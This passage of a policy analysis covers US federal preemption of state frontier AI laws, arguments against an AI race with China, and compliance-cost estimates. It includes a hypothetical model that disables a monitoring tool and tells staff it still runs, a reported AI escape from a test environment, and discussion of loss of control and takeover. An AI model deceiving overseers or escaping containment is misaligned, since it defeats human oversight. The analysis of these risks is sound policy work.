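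Congress did not act on any of this before the elections. In *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, McDaniel (2026) found members more willing to regulate AI in September but saw no quick way to a law. Late that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before November concerned electricity costs, and News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) described even it as relatively toothless.

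### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026. On November 19 Trahan backed replacing the federal ceiling on state AI rules with a floor, which would let states keep stricter laws. The SAFE AI Act, another bill outlined the same day, would also preserve stricter state laws.

A federal floor would not give developers the relief from state rules that the China-race argument is used to justify. States such as California could still add their own duties to the federal ones, so American developers would face at least as many rules as before, and perhaps more. They would gain some uniformity only if the federal rules were strong enough that states stopped writing their own.

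Federal preemption of state AI laws now requires agreement between Democratic leaders in Congress and President Trump, who want very different things from it. The Democrats will decide which bills reach a vote from January, and they are unlikely to bring up a bill that limits state laws unless it also places substantial duties on developers. Trump can veto a bill he thinks imposes too many. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londono (2026) of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, sees this as an opening for light rules that both sides can accept, and notes that the administration still wants a light touch. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the midterms but thinks the elections could lead to a federal standard.

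If the two sides can't agree, state laws stay in force and states can keep adding to them. Delay therefore hurts companies more than states, and gives companies that want a single national rule a reason to accept stricter federal duties than they would have accepted in 2025. Republicans could still try to attach preemption to a bill in the last weeks of the old Congress, but they would need Democratic votes in the Senate, and Democrats have little reason to accept a weaker deal in December than they could get in January.

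By early December 2026 there had been 11 attempts to override state AI laws: the moratorium, the defence bill, the order's seven tools and the two House bills with a ceiling. None had displaced a state law. One of them, the lawsuit in Colorado, had led the state to agree to pause enforcement, but Colorado's own legislature replaced the law.

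## The cases for a single national standard and for state authority

People who reject both deregulation and a halt to AI development still have to decide who should write the rules. One view is that Congress should override state laws on frontier models but impose real duties on developers in exchange. Another is that states should stay free to set stricter rules than Congress does, especially while Congress has passed none.

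### The case for one national standard

A developer trains a frontier model once and sells it everywhere, so a California rule about training in practice applies to the whole country. People in Ohio have to live with the rule but can't vote for the legislators who wrote it. This is a strong reason to treat frontier AI as a federal matter. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) does so in its opening line, which describes the bill as a measure for overseeing frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce".

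Fifty sets of rules would also waste effort. States considered more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025 and passed more than 100, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington. Few frontier safety laws exist so far, but the burden could grow as it did with privacy law. Congress never passed a comprehensive privacy statute, and Aalok Mehta of CSIS thinks the resulting mix of state laws is a heavy burden on companies, especially small ones. Frontier developers can afford lawyers, but they have fewer people who understand how a model could cause a catastrophe, and those people would have less time for testing if they had to reconcile two states' definitions of a safety incident.

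Federal agencies also know things that states don't. To check a company's conclusion that its model gives no useful help with biological weapons, an official may need to know which steps real weapons programmes found hardest, and much of that information is classified. The Great American AI Act, the draft that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026, would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI from 2027 to 2029. It would also let CAISI pay technical experts more than the normal civil-service scale, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Trahan's office. Few state agencies could match those resources.

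Finally, only the federal government can stop a model nationwide. The FRONTIER Act, which the same two sponsors introduced in July, would let it restrict a frontier model that poses an imminent catastrophic risk. A summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026) describes fines of up to $10 million per violation per day for disobeying an order, and criminal penalties for doing so wilfully. The developer could ask for a quick hearing at which the government would have to justify the order. SB 53 and the RAISE Act contain no comparable power. Anthropic held back its Mythos model in April, but no authority could have forced it to, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026) points out, and another company might have released such a model.

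Federal officials could restrict a frontier model over imminent catastrophic risk only through this emergency power, so it would protect companies as well as the public. In June the Commerce Department forced two Anthropic models off the market with a private letter and no hearing. Under the bill, officials who feared a catastrophe would have to defend their order and send it to Congress, although they might still try to act on other grounds, such as export control.

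### How much of this depends on China

The case for a single national standard does not depend on competition with China. If no Chinese company could train a frontier model, American companies would still sell the same model in every state, and only the federal government could consult classified intelligence or stop a model everywhere at once.

The China-race argument gives little support to this bargain, because an audit takes the same amount of engineers' time whether the federal government or California requires it. Anyone who mainly worries that compliance will let China catch up has a reason to remove the state duties without replacing them, as the 2025 moratorium would have done.

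Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican and one of the sponsors, did mention foreign rivals, saying that the country needs both innovation and guardrails "to stay ahead of our adversaries". But her example was an incident in which, she said, one of America's own most advanced AI systems had broken out of its developer's testing environment that week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. She wanted companies to have to disclose such incidents. Scott Peters, a California Democrat and another sponsor, asked for uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" and did not mention rivals. Both statements appear in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office.

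Dean Ball, who helped write the AI Action Plan, has proposed a similar exchange since leaving the White House in August 2025, pairing transparency duties for frontier developers with preemption of some state laws. Anthropic and OpenAI both prefer a national standard but have supported state laws in the meantime. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 in September 2025, it said that frontier safety belonged at the federal level but that AI would keep advancing before Washington reached agreement. It had already published a template for transparency rules that a state or Congress could adopt. CSIS was surprised that the template included no duty to protect a model's weights from theft.

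The companies supported the Illinois audit law, but it is unclear whether they would still accept such duties in a federal law if they could get preemption with weaker requirements.

### The case for state authority

Defenders of state laws point to Congress's record. It has worked on comprehensive privacy legislation for more than 20 years without passing any. Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If Congress bars state rules now and only promises federal ones, there may be no rules in the meantime. The 40 attorneys general who opposed the moratorium in 2025 objected that it offered no federal scheme to replace the laws it would suspend.

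States have also learned from one another. None of the later bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan copied SB 1047's shutdown requirement. SB 53 was the first state frontier bill to cover loss of control, and lawmakers in New York, Illinois and Massachusetts then added it to theirs. California and New York both considered outside audits and dropped them, but the June draft in Congress follows Illinois in requiring them. CSIS concludes that the states' work should inform a federal law, and the draft's resemblance to the state laws is good evidence that the states' work already has.

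Still, the states may be learning what companies will tolerate as much as what works. The same few developers comment on every bill, and CSIS suspects that other states copied California's light version because that was easiest. CSIS calls the most widely accepted measures a minimum common denominator.

Mehta quotes Justice Louis Brandeis's 1932 remark that a state may serve as a "laboratory" and try experiments "without risk to the rest of the country". This fits frontier AI imperfectly. If Illinois requires a useless audit, developers bear the cost wherever they are, and if a state's rule fails to prevent a catastrophe, the damage may spread beyond that state. But other states and Congress can still see how the audits work and decide whether to copy them, which they couldn't do if a federal ceiling had blocked the audits.

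#### The CSIS argument about American leadership

The day after Trump's December 2025 order, Mehta argued that attacking state laws would harm American leadership in AI. Americans distrust AI and the companies that make it. If the federal government removes state protections before it has any of its own, people will trust AI less and adopt it more slowly, while China invests heavily in adoption. The United States also has no national rules to offer other countries, so it will find it harder to persuade them to agree on a common set, which American companies need to expand abroad.

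This argument accepts the aim of beating China and uses it to oppose the order. The point about foreign rules is convincing, since a government that wants others to adopt a common standard must be able to say what the standard is. The point about adoption is weaker. Mehta cites a poll in which most Americans want safety rules, but people often use products they think the government should regulate more. He gives no evidence that preemption makes people or businesses use AI less.

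Mehta also calls preemption "a worthwhile goal" if a real federal framework comes with it. His objection therefore applies to the order and the moratorium, but much less to Obernolte and Trahan's proposal.

#### Republicans and Democrats who defend the states

Marsha Blackburn said in 2025 that Congress could not block state laws until it had passed federal ones on children's online safety and privacy. She does not oppose preemption in principle. The full name of her own federal bill, the TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, includes the phrase "Eliminating Regulatory Interstate Chaos".

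Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, evidently sees no conflict between strict federal rules and letting states set their own. He opposed the moratorium partly on federalism grounds, saying that states should be able to try different regimes. He also introduced a bill with Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, that would bar developers from deploying their most advanced systems unless they took part in a federal testing programme. The programme would look for signs of loss of control, among other dangers.

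Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida called taking away states' power to regulate AI a "subsidy to Big Tech". He wanted Florida to be able to address online censorship, apps that prey on children, and data centres' use of water and power. A deal that left those issues to the states might resolve much of his complaint while still overriding every state frontier safety law. The June draft comes close to this, because it would preempt only laws about developing models and let states regulate their use.

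Democrats are also divided. Three, including Trahan, co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, but the House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the June draft within hours of its release, as DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) reports.

### One developer under a floor and under a ceiling

Imagine a company in San Francisco with $2 billion in yearly revenue and a model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations. It is subject to SB 53 and, since it sells the model in New York, to the RAISE Act. Suppose that Congress has also enacted the federal duties in the June draft, including an audit every six months by a licensed outside auditor. (Illinois is left out to keep the example short.)

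An auditor finishes its work in March. In April, during ordinary coding work, the model switches off a monitoring tool and tells staff the tool is still running. An engineer notices before any harm occurs, and the company concludes that the behaviour makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

Under a federal floor, state laws still apply. New York gives a company 72 hours to report and California gives it 15 days, so the company can write one report within 72 hours and send it to both states. Companies usually handle overlapping rules this way, by meeting the strictest one. This fails only when two rules contradict each other, for example if one state required a company to publish something that another required it to keep secret.

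Under a ceiling, the company may not have to tell anyone. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) explains that the state laws' definition of a critical safety incident includes models that deceive their developers to evade monitoring, while the June draft's definition leaves them out. The company must give its auditor unredacted records, so the auditor might find the episode in September and would then report it to CAISI. By then the company could have spent five months using the same model to help build its successor.

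| | Federal floor | Federal ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plan | One document that satisfies all three laws | One document that satisfies the federal law |
| Outside audit | Every six months | Every six months |
| Model deceives its developer | Report to New York in 72 hours and California in 15 days | No clear duty to report |
| Maximum fine for filing every report of some other serious incident ten days late | $12 million | $10 million |
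| New state duties on development | Possible at any time | Blocked for three years |

The fines are based on the federal maximum of $1 million a day. Under the floor, California and New York would each add $1 million if they counted a late report as a single first violation. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the states might count several violations in one day, which would raise the total.

In this example the ceiling saves the company little work, because the audit is the most demanding duty and it applies either way. The company mainly gains protection from new duties that states might add later. The public loses an early warning about a deceptive model, but Congress could restore it by adding one line to the federal definition.

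The choice between a federal floor and a federal ceiling would matter more to a smaller developer. The federal draft covers only companies with more than $50 million in revenue, while SB 53 places some basic duties on any company that trains a frontier model. A well-funded start-up with little revenue would therefore owe California a transparency report if the federal law were a floor that left SB 53 in place, but would owe no one a report if it were a ceiling that overrode SB 53.

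### Is a weak ceiling worse for safety than a patchwork?

A federal ceiling with no federal duties is clearly worse than the current state laws, since it removes their protections and adds none. The June draft is harder to judge. Its auditors would assess whether a company's precautions are adequate, while Illinois audits check only whether the company follows its own policies, and California and New York require no audit. When it first took full effect, the draft might well make developers safer than the state laws do now. Supporters of a national standard can also argue that safety doesn't increase in proportion to the number of states reviewing similar safety plans.

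Three states enacted frontier safety laws in under two years, between Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and the Illinois audit law. A three-year ceiling could outlast several generations of models, and the states could not respond if one of those models behaved in a way Congress had not foreseen. The draft's timing makes this worse, because preemption would end three years after enactment but the first audit could come as late as one year after. If preemption began at once, a third of the period could pass before the first audit. Congress could fix this by starting preemption only when the audits begin.

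A ceiling also depends on one agency doing its job. CAISI would license the auditors, and the Commerce Secretary would appoint its director. Trump had ordered the Commerce Department to publish a list of state laws, and for months it failed to do so. If CAISI licensed lenient auditors, or hardly any, the federal duties would mean little, and states could not make up for it with duties of their own. As a partial safeguard, the draft would let state attorneys general receive the audit reports and go to court to enforce the federal rules, but they could not enforce a duty that Congress had left out.

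When the draft came out, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI said that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts", according to Roll Call. This is a fair test, and it also supports short time limits, because a ceiling that passes today could fail in two years.

### Can a floor satisfy those who want uniformity?

A federal floor can make new state duties less likely, though it can't give companies what they most want, which is certainty that no state will add one next year. States passed frontier safety laws when there was no federal one, and a legislature has less reason to write its own audit rule if a good federal audit already exists. States can also agree to accept a federal report in place of their own, as SB 53 allows for incident reports in some cases.

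A ceiling wouldn't make everything uniform either, because many state laws don't fit neatly into the June draft's division between developing a model and using it. If a state ordered chatbot companies to protect children, and a company could comply only by retraining its model, a court would have to decide whether the law regulated development or use, and companies might wait years for the certainty they were promised.

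The FRONTIER Act is meant to preempt state law more narrowly, only on the tasks that the federal law takes on. Capitol Releases quotes Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that promotes independent audits of AI developers, who had doubts about the June draft but praised the new bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. How much power states keep would depend largely on how broadly a court read each task. If the federal task is incident reporting in general, California could not require a report on the deceptive model in the example, even if the federal law required none. California could require one if the task is only reporting the incidents that the federal law lists. A company that wants uniformity will prefer the broad reading, while someone worried about losing control of AI has good reason to insist on the narrow one.

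## The case that racing makes loss of control more likely

A person can favour strict rules on AI, federal or state, and still want the United States to build the most capable systems before China does. Several scholars reject that goal. They argue that a race would raise the chance that nobody controls the winning system, so a country that drops safety rules in order to win defeats its own purpose. The argument has three steps:

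1. If the people who build a very capable system can't control it, building it first wins them nothing.
2. Haste makes it more likely that they will fail to control it.
3. When one country drops its rules to go faster, it gives its rival a reason to do the same, so both take more risk and neither gains much of a lead.

### Why an uncontrolled system is no prize

In November 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) grants the main assumption behind such proposals, that superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. The paper argues that anyone who believes this must also believe that the system could defeat the country that built it if that country lost control of it.

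If the winner of the race would gain a decisive advantage, loss of control is also more likely. Rivals could keep up with gradual progress, or see the danger coming and interfere, so a decisive advantage requires a sudden leap, probably because AI systems are rapidly designing better ones. Methods that control one generation may fail on a far more capable one, and developers would have very little time to find new methods.

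This is a serious problem for Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expected both rapid progress and a decisive advantage. It is much less of a problem for Brad Smith of Microsoft, who thinks of winning as getting other countries to adopt American technology, which doesn't require a sudden leap.

Keeping control of the system would not remove every danger either. Besides a takeover by a misaligned system, *Against racing to AGI* lists four other ways advanced AI could cause a catastrophe: deliberate misuse, a war to stop a rival's project, a series of disruptions that society can't absorb, and a gradual transfer of power to AI as competition pushes people to rely on it more. Katzke and Futerman add that the few people in charge of an American superintelligence would have the same advantage over other Americans as over China. They agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese dominance if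 the United States stayed a democracy, but a hurried, secret project would make the survival of that democracy less certain.

### Why haste makes control harder

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider a race that doubles the speed of development. If each generation of models would otherwise last a year before a better one replaced it, in a race it would last six months, and researchers would have half as long to study it and use it in their own work. Developers would then reach each level of ability with less safety research done. Competition would reduce that research further by drawing staff and computing power away from safety.

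Faster progress can help safety researchers by giving them capable models to study sooner, since results from weak models may not hold for strong ones. But a slower developer eventually gets the same models and has longer to study each one. Abiri points out that researchers with full access to current models still struggle to stop them from deceiving people and exploiting loopholes, and concludes that they lack understanding more than access. He cites the Asilomar conference of 1975, where biologists who had paused some genetic engineering agreed on containment rules and then resumed it safely. The biologists had an easier task, since there was hardly a biotechnology industry yet to compete with them.

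Racing also makes the results of safety research less useful. Much of that research consists of tests for dangerous abilities, deception or hidden aims, and a bad result helps only if developers can still stop. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum call the ability to stop "capability restraint", a term they borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Some safeguards also depend on legislatures and treaties, which more computers can't speed up.

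Most of this case is based on reasoning rather than measurement. The historical evidence comes from other technologies. For example, according to a Harvard study that Abiri cites, officials carried out nuclear tests without understanding the fallout because they worried more about failing to deter an enemy. Haste very plausibly raises the risk of losing control, but nobody knows by how much.

### Why one country's haste spreads

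Whether two countries end up racing depends partly on how each values the possible outcomes. The numbers below are illustrations, and higher is better.

| | Both hold back | Only one races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters of racing, as *Against racing to AGI* describes them | 3 each | Racer 4, other 0 | 2 each |
| Revised values in *Against racing to AGI* | 3 each | Racer 3, other 0 | 1 each |
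| Katzke and Futerman | 10 each | Racer 2, other 0 | 1 each |

The top row is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that neither raced. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the value of a mutual race because of the added risks, and the value of racing alone because a decisive advantage is less likely than supporters of racing think. They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. But in the revised numbers racing is still never the worse choice. It is worth the same as holding back if the other side holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if the other side races. Their case therefore depends on two further claims, that a country can influence whether its rival races and that cooperation has benefits of its own.

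The bottom row is a trust dilemma, in which each country wants to hold back as long as the other does. Suppose a government thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*. Holding back is then worth 10*p* on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better when *p* is above one ninth, or about 11%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement.

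But if a government values winning alone at 12 instead of 2, it is back in a prisoner's dilemma. Governments' beliefs about loss of control therefore matter more than the correct values. President Trump, who says that robots won't take over the world, has no reason to accept the numbers in the bottom row. Katzke and Futerman assume well-informed governments, whereas Rendall and colleagues expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence.

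If the United States announces a race and removes its safety rules, China's leaders may conclude that they have to race too. Rendall and colleagues see no clear sign that China is already racing to superintelligence, and quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who calls the story of such a race "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors".

There is little direct evidence so far that American deregulation has caused Chinese deregulation. Abiri notes that Beijing dropped a general licensing requirement from its draft rules on generative AI in July 2023, apparently to help its industry. The change suggests that competition can weaken rules, but it came 18 months before Trump repealed Biden's order, so it can't have been a response to the repeal.

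### Being overtaken and going to war

Rendall and colleagues discuss loss of control alongside two older dangers of arms races. The United States might provoke a race and lose, which would leave it worse off than if it had never started one, or the race might lead to war.

Katzke and Futerman describe a dilemma for an American superintelligence project. China could copy the work and erase the lead if it can spy on the project, and may attack the data centres before the project is finished if it can't. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country bombing a nuclear power to stop seemingly harmless research. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and warn that a race could make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides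 might expect to win.

These dangers make loss of control more likely too, because a government that fears defeat or attack will be reluctant to pause when a safety test goes badly.

### From racing to deregulation

A country could avoid racing to superintelligence and still have few safety rules, so the case against racing is not quite a case for regulation. Abiri connects the two by arguing that deregulating for national security makes sense only under three conditions, all of which he rejects: the resulting lead will last, the rules cause enough delay to matter, and arriving first adds more security than the lack of oversight takes away.

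Abiri argues that AI advances spread within months through published models, staff who change jobs, and theft. This argument is much weaker if AI takes over AI research and a few months become enough to pull far ahead. The case against deregulation then has to rest on how hard it is to control such a system.

His evidence on how much rules delay companies comes mostly from other industries. Britain's financial regulator let firms try out new products under supervision, and the time they needed for authorisation fell by 40%. The median time the US Food and Drug Administration took to review a new drug fell from 26.6 months to about 9.9 after Congress let it charge companies fees and made other reforms. These examples show that a well-funded regulator can work much faster, but its reviews may still take a long time. A review of 9.9 months would be longer than the six-month lead that Senator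 Lummis described in 2025.

Abiri's remaining objection is that deregulation would itself harm security. He expects it to help hostile states spread propaganda in the near term, and later to put biological weapons within reach of small groups. In the long term, he fears an AGI that nobody can recall or repair once it is in use. For example, an AI told to defend military networks might attack any system it classified as hostile. Abiri goes too far when he writes that deregulation "guarantees" the use of AGI that people can't control. A careful company might keep control without being forced to, but without rules, everyone depends on every leading company being careful.

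### Amodei's call and the replies

Some of the executives who now want slower AI development once argued against it by citing the rivalry with China. Abiri recounts that in 2023 Dario Amodei of Anthropic warned a Senate subcommittee that pausing American development would give power to "adversaries who do not share our values". A year later he wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

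In September 2026, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that developers had to improve AI more slowly so that work on preventing its risks could keep up. He concluded that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since about that summer. He did not propose a halt, and he expected progress to "still seem fast". *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026) reports that Amodei also asked for independent auditors, and that the leaders of rival companies quickly backed a slower pace.

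The executives were also under pressure from their own staff. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic boss calls for slowing pace of AI development* (2026), the researcher Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic a few days earlier, accusing it and OpenAI, where Coxon had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". More than 1,000 AI workers had petitioned the US government.

Amodei still asserted in the same essay that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, criticises him for offering little argument for this, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh every other source of national strength.

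Trump's reply, "whoever wins AI, wins", is true only if the winner controls what it has built, which opponents of racing dispute. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, took Trump's side, although Amodei had also asked for negotiations with China. David Sacks's charge of "regulatory capture" was about Amodei's motive and did not address whether the danger was real.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (November 2026) argued that the chance of losing control of AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what is happening inside it, and whether they will, or must, hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejected the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster. Training a model carefully, examining its inner workings and holding it back all take time, so his argument is also one against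 haste.

Amodei proposed principles for legislation, including risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators with the same access as employees, and a speed limit to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, reviews each one in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He objects that Amodei merely asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

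### OpenAI's proposed limits

On November 30 Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). In 2025 Altman had opposed requiring government approval before release. He was now proposing that companies justify each major step, although under an agreement among themselves.

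OpenAI suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A single number would make it easier to check whether a company was keeping to the agreement. But Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also feared that such a limit would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its behaviour. That would be unfortunate, because imperfect rewards are one known cause of misalignment. Perplexity also doesn't measure whether a model's aims are the ones its developers intended, so the agreement would depend heavily on what counted as an adequate safeguard.

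An agreement among American companies alone would also do nothing to slow Chinese ones.

### What if a less careful rival keeps going?

Katzke and Futerman give an example that favours racing. In it, the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If the United States holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, which Washington considers just as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control. A government concerned only with its own country's survival would go ahead, even though losing control could kill everyone.

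The choice reverses if an agreement, or simply a less threatening American policy, cuts the 20% to 5%. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a country should race if its rival is certain to race whatever happens, but they say no rival is certain to. Leaving that question open is a large concession, because many supporters of the China-race argument think China will race regardless. The two sides therefore disagree here more about China's behaviour than about AI.

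An agreement would need a way to detect cheating. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible as long as training the best models requires huge data centres, which are hard to hide. Better algorithms could eventually let smaller groups build dangerous systems on ordinary hardware, so Rendall and colleagues doubt that restrictions could work forever. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could still lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

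Countries could also threaten to sabotage each other's projects, an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang call "mutually assured AI malfunction". Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this might buy time, but they worry that if data centres become too secure to hack, the only threat left might be a missile strike.

Some measures would help even if China never agreed to slow down. No country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence, so Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing methods for keeping AI under control. During the Cold War, the United States similarly gave the Soviet Union information about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. A careless rival might ignore the methods, though, and some of them might also make its AI more useful.

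### What if misalignment is easier to fix than critics fear?

If developers can fix each fault as it appears, rushing reduces safety only slightly. Rendall and colleagues don't claim to know that developers can't do this. They cite a 2023 survey in which 40% of AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance of power-seeking AI by 2043. A power-seeking system might not be capable enough to escape control, so the survey doesn't show that 40% expected a catastrophe. Rendall and colleagues also quote a review by the researcher Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be extremely confident either that misaligned AI poses a large threat to human survival or that it poses none.

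Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that when nobody knows how hard a problem is, it is unwise to choose a plan that works only if the problem is easy. This is persuasive if the alternative has only minor drawbacks, but a supporter of racing will answer that Chinese dominance is not a minor drawback. Extra time also helps most if misalignment is hard to solve but solvable. If the problem is trivial, developers don't need the time, and if it is impossible, the time only postpones the failure unless people use it to decide not to build the system.

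### Does it matter that companies would benefit?

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes the charge of self-interest more carefully than Sacks does. When Amodei called for a slowdown, Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public while describing a possible market of $30 trillion. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that keep its competitors from catching up.

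Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can become a race to the bottom, and doubts that the industry should police itself. Sacks shared this distrust but told worried companies to slow down on their own. If the concern is that Anthropic might write rules that favor itself, it would be better to have someone else write them than to have no rules.

The underlying argument is also older than Amodei's call. Katzke and Futerman finished their paper in December 2024, when he was still arguing for military superiority through AI.

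## How much safety rules slow frontier developers

People who make the China-race argument fear that safety rules will force AI developers to slow down, which opponents of racing want them to do. How much a rule slows developers depends on what it requires, and the frontier safety laws that states have passed so far seem to slow them very little.

A safety rule can cost a developer money, take up staff time, delay the release of a finished model, or delay research and training. Only delays to research and training directly shorten the American lead in AI capability. If a developer must wait three months to start training a model, every later model may also come three months late. Delaying the release of a finished model mainly costs the developer sales. Lost money affects the race only to the extent that it would have paid for more research.

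### Estimates for frontier developers

There seems to be no published estimate of what SB 53 costs a developer. The nearest is for New York's RAISE Act, which now closely follows SB 53. Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked leading AI models to read the bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so even the highest estimate is less than a year's work for one and a half employees.

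Asking a chatbot is a weak method, and Rinehart takes the wide range as a sign of how unpredictable the law could be. But Rinehart opposed the bill and had no reason to make the burden look small. The piece was written for the American Enterprise Institute, a donor-funded think tank that favours free markets. At the time, the bill also required outside audits and banned the release of unreasonably risky models, but New York later dropped both provisions.

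Rinehart had already tried this method on the reporting rule that Biden's Commerce Department proposed in 2024. The department expected the rule to take 5,000 hours a year across up to 15 companies, or 333 hours each, according to Rinehart's *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (2025). Three business groups objected that this was far too low. For the first year, Rinehart got estimates of 280 hours from ChatGPT, 380 from Grok and 1,140 from Claude. Official estimates of paperwork are often much too high or much too low. But even if the department's estimate was ten times too low, each company would have needed fewer than two full-time people to comply.

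The Future Society, a non-profit that wanted stricter rules, estimated the cost of complying with the European Parliament's draft of the EU's rules on general-purpose models. That draft was tougher than the alternatives then under negotiation. Its *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) assumes that a developer adds five people to test each model, pays an outside evaluator and writes extra documentation. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, compliance would cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion. For a model trained with a hundredth of the computation, the share would be 1.34%.

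The Future Society called its estimate an upper bound, but that is doubtful because it left out the cost of protecting a model against theft, perhaps the most expensive duty. The EU has since adopted a code of practice that developers can follow to show that they comply with the final law. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judges that the code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". The code gives no cost but states that assessing and reducing the risks "merits significant investment of time and resources", according to *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act*. Even if the true cost were ten times The Future Society's figure, it would still be below 1% of the investment.

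### Estimates for every business that uses AI

The large numbers in this debate come from studies of other laws. Jordan Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce cites a figure for Colorado. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, gives one for its own state, and CCIA, a trade group funded by technology companies, gives one for the whole country. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) repeats two figures for Europe from earlier studies.

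| Source | What the estimate covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Crenshaw, citing the Common Sense Institute | Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by AI systems | 40,000 jobs and $7 billion of output |
| James Madison Institute | A law like Colorado's in Florida | $38 billion |
| CCIA | Gain to the federal budget if Congress overrides state AI laws | About $600 billion |
| *Red Teaming AI Policy* | The EU's AI Act, for AI systems in general | Up to €400,000 for some systems, or up to 17% of development costs |
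| Germany's statistical office, in *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* | The EU's duties for one "high-risk" system, such as software for choosing job applicants | About $600,000, then $100,000 a year |

None of these figures measures what it costs to comply with a frontier safety law. Most of CCIA's total, for example, is $561 billion in extra federal revenue, and the rest is savings on government contracts. To estimate those savings, CCIA starts with the $126 billion a year that the federal government spends on consultants, accountants and similar contractors, and supposes that one of these contractors might have to certify one AI model for California and another for New York.

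Totals like these are large mainly because the laws cover so many businesses. California's official assessment of new privacy rules, which Rinehart examines, estimated that one requirement would take each business 120 hours in the first year and cost it $6,768. If all 52,326 businesses under the privacy law had to comply, the total would be $354 million. If 15 frontier developers each paid the same amount, the total would be about $100,000.

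The percentages don't apply to frontier models either. For a small company that spends $1 million developing a tool to sort job applications, 17% is $170,000, which lawyers and testers could easily use up. For a $2 billion frontier model, 17% is $340 million, enough to employ 680 people for a year at $500,000 each. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires work on that scale.

Laws like Colorado's could still slow frontier research indirectly. If banks and hospitals buy less AI because they fear lawsuits, developers earn less and have less to invest. This effect is hard to see in Anthropic's sales. Its revenue in the first half of 2026 was about 13.5 times what it had been a year earlier (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), although states had passed more than 100 AI laws in 2025.

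### One developer's compliance bill

Suppose a developer employs 20 people full-time to comply with frontier safety laws, at $500,000 each including overheads. The team would cost $10 million a year. Both the headcount and the cost per person are generous assumptions, since 20 people work about 14 times as many hours as Rinehart's highest figure for the RAISE Act.

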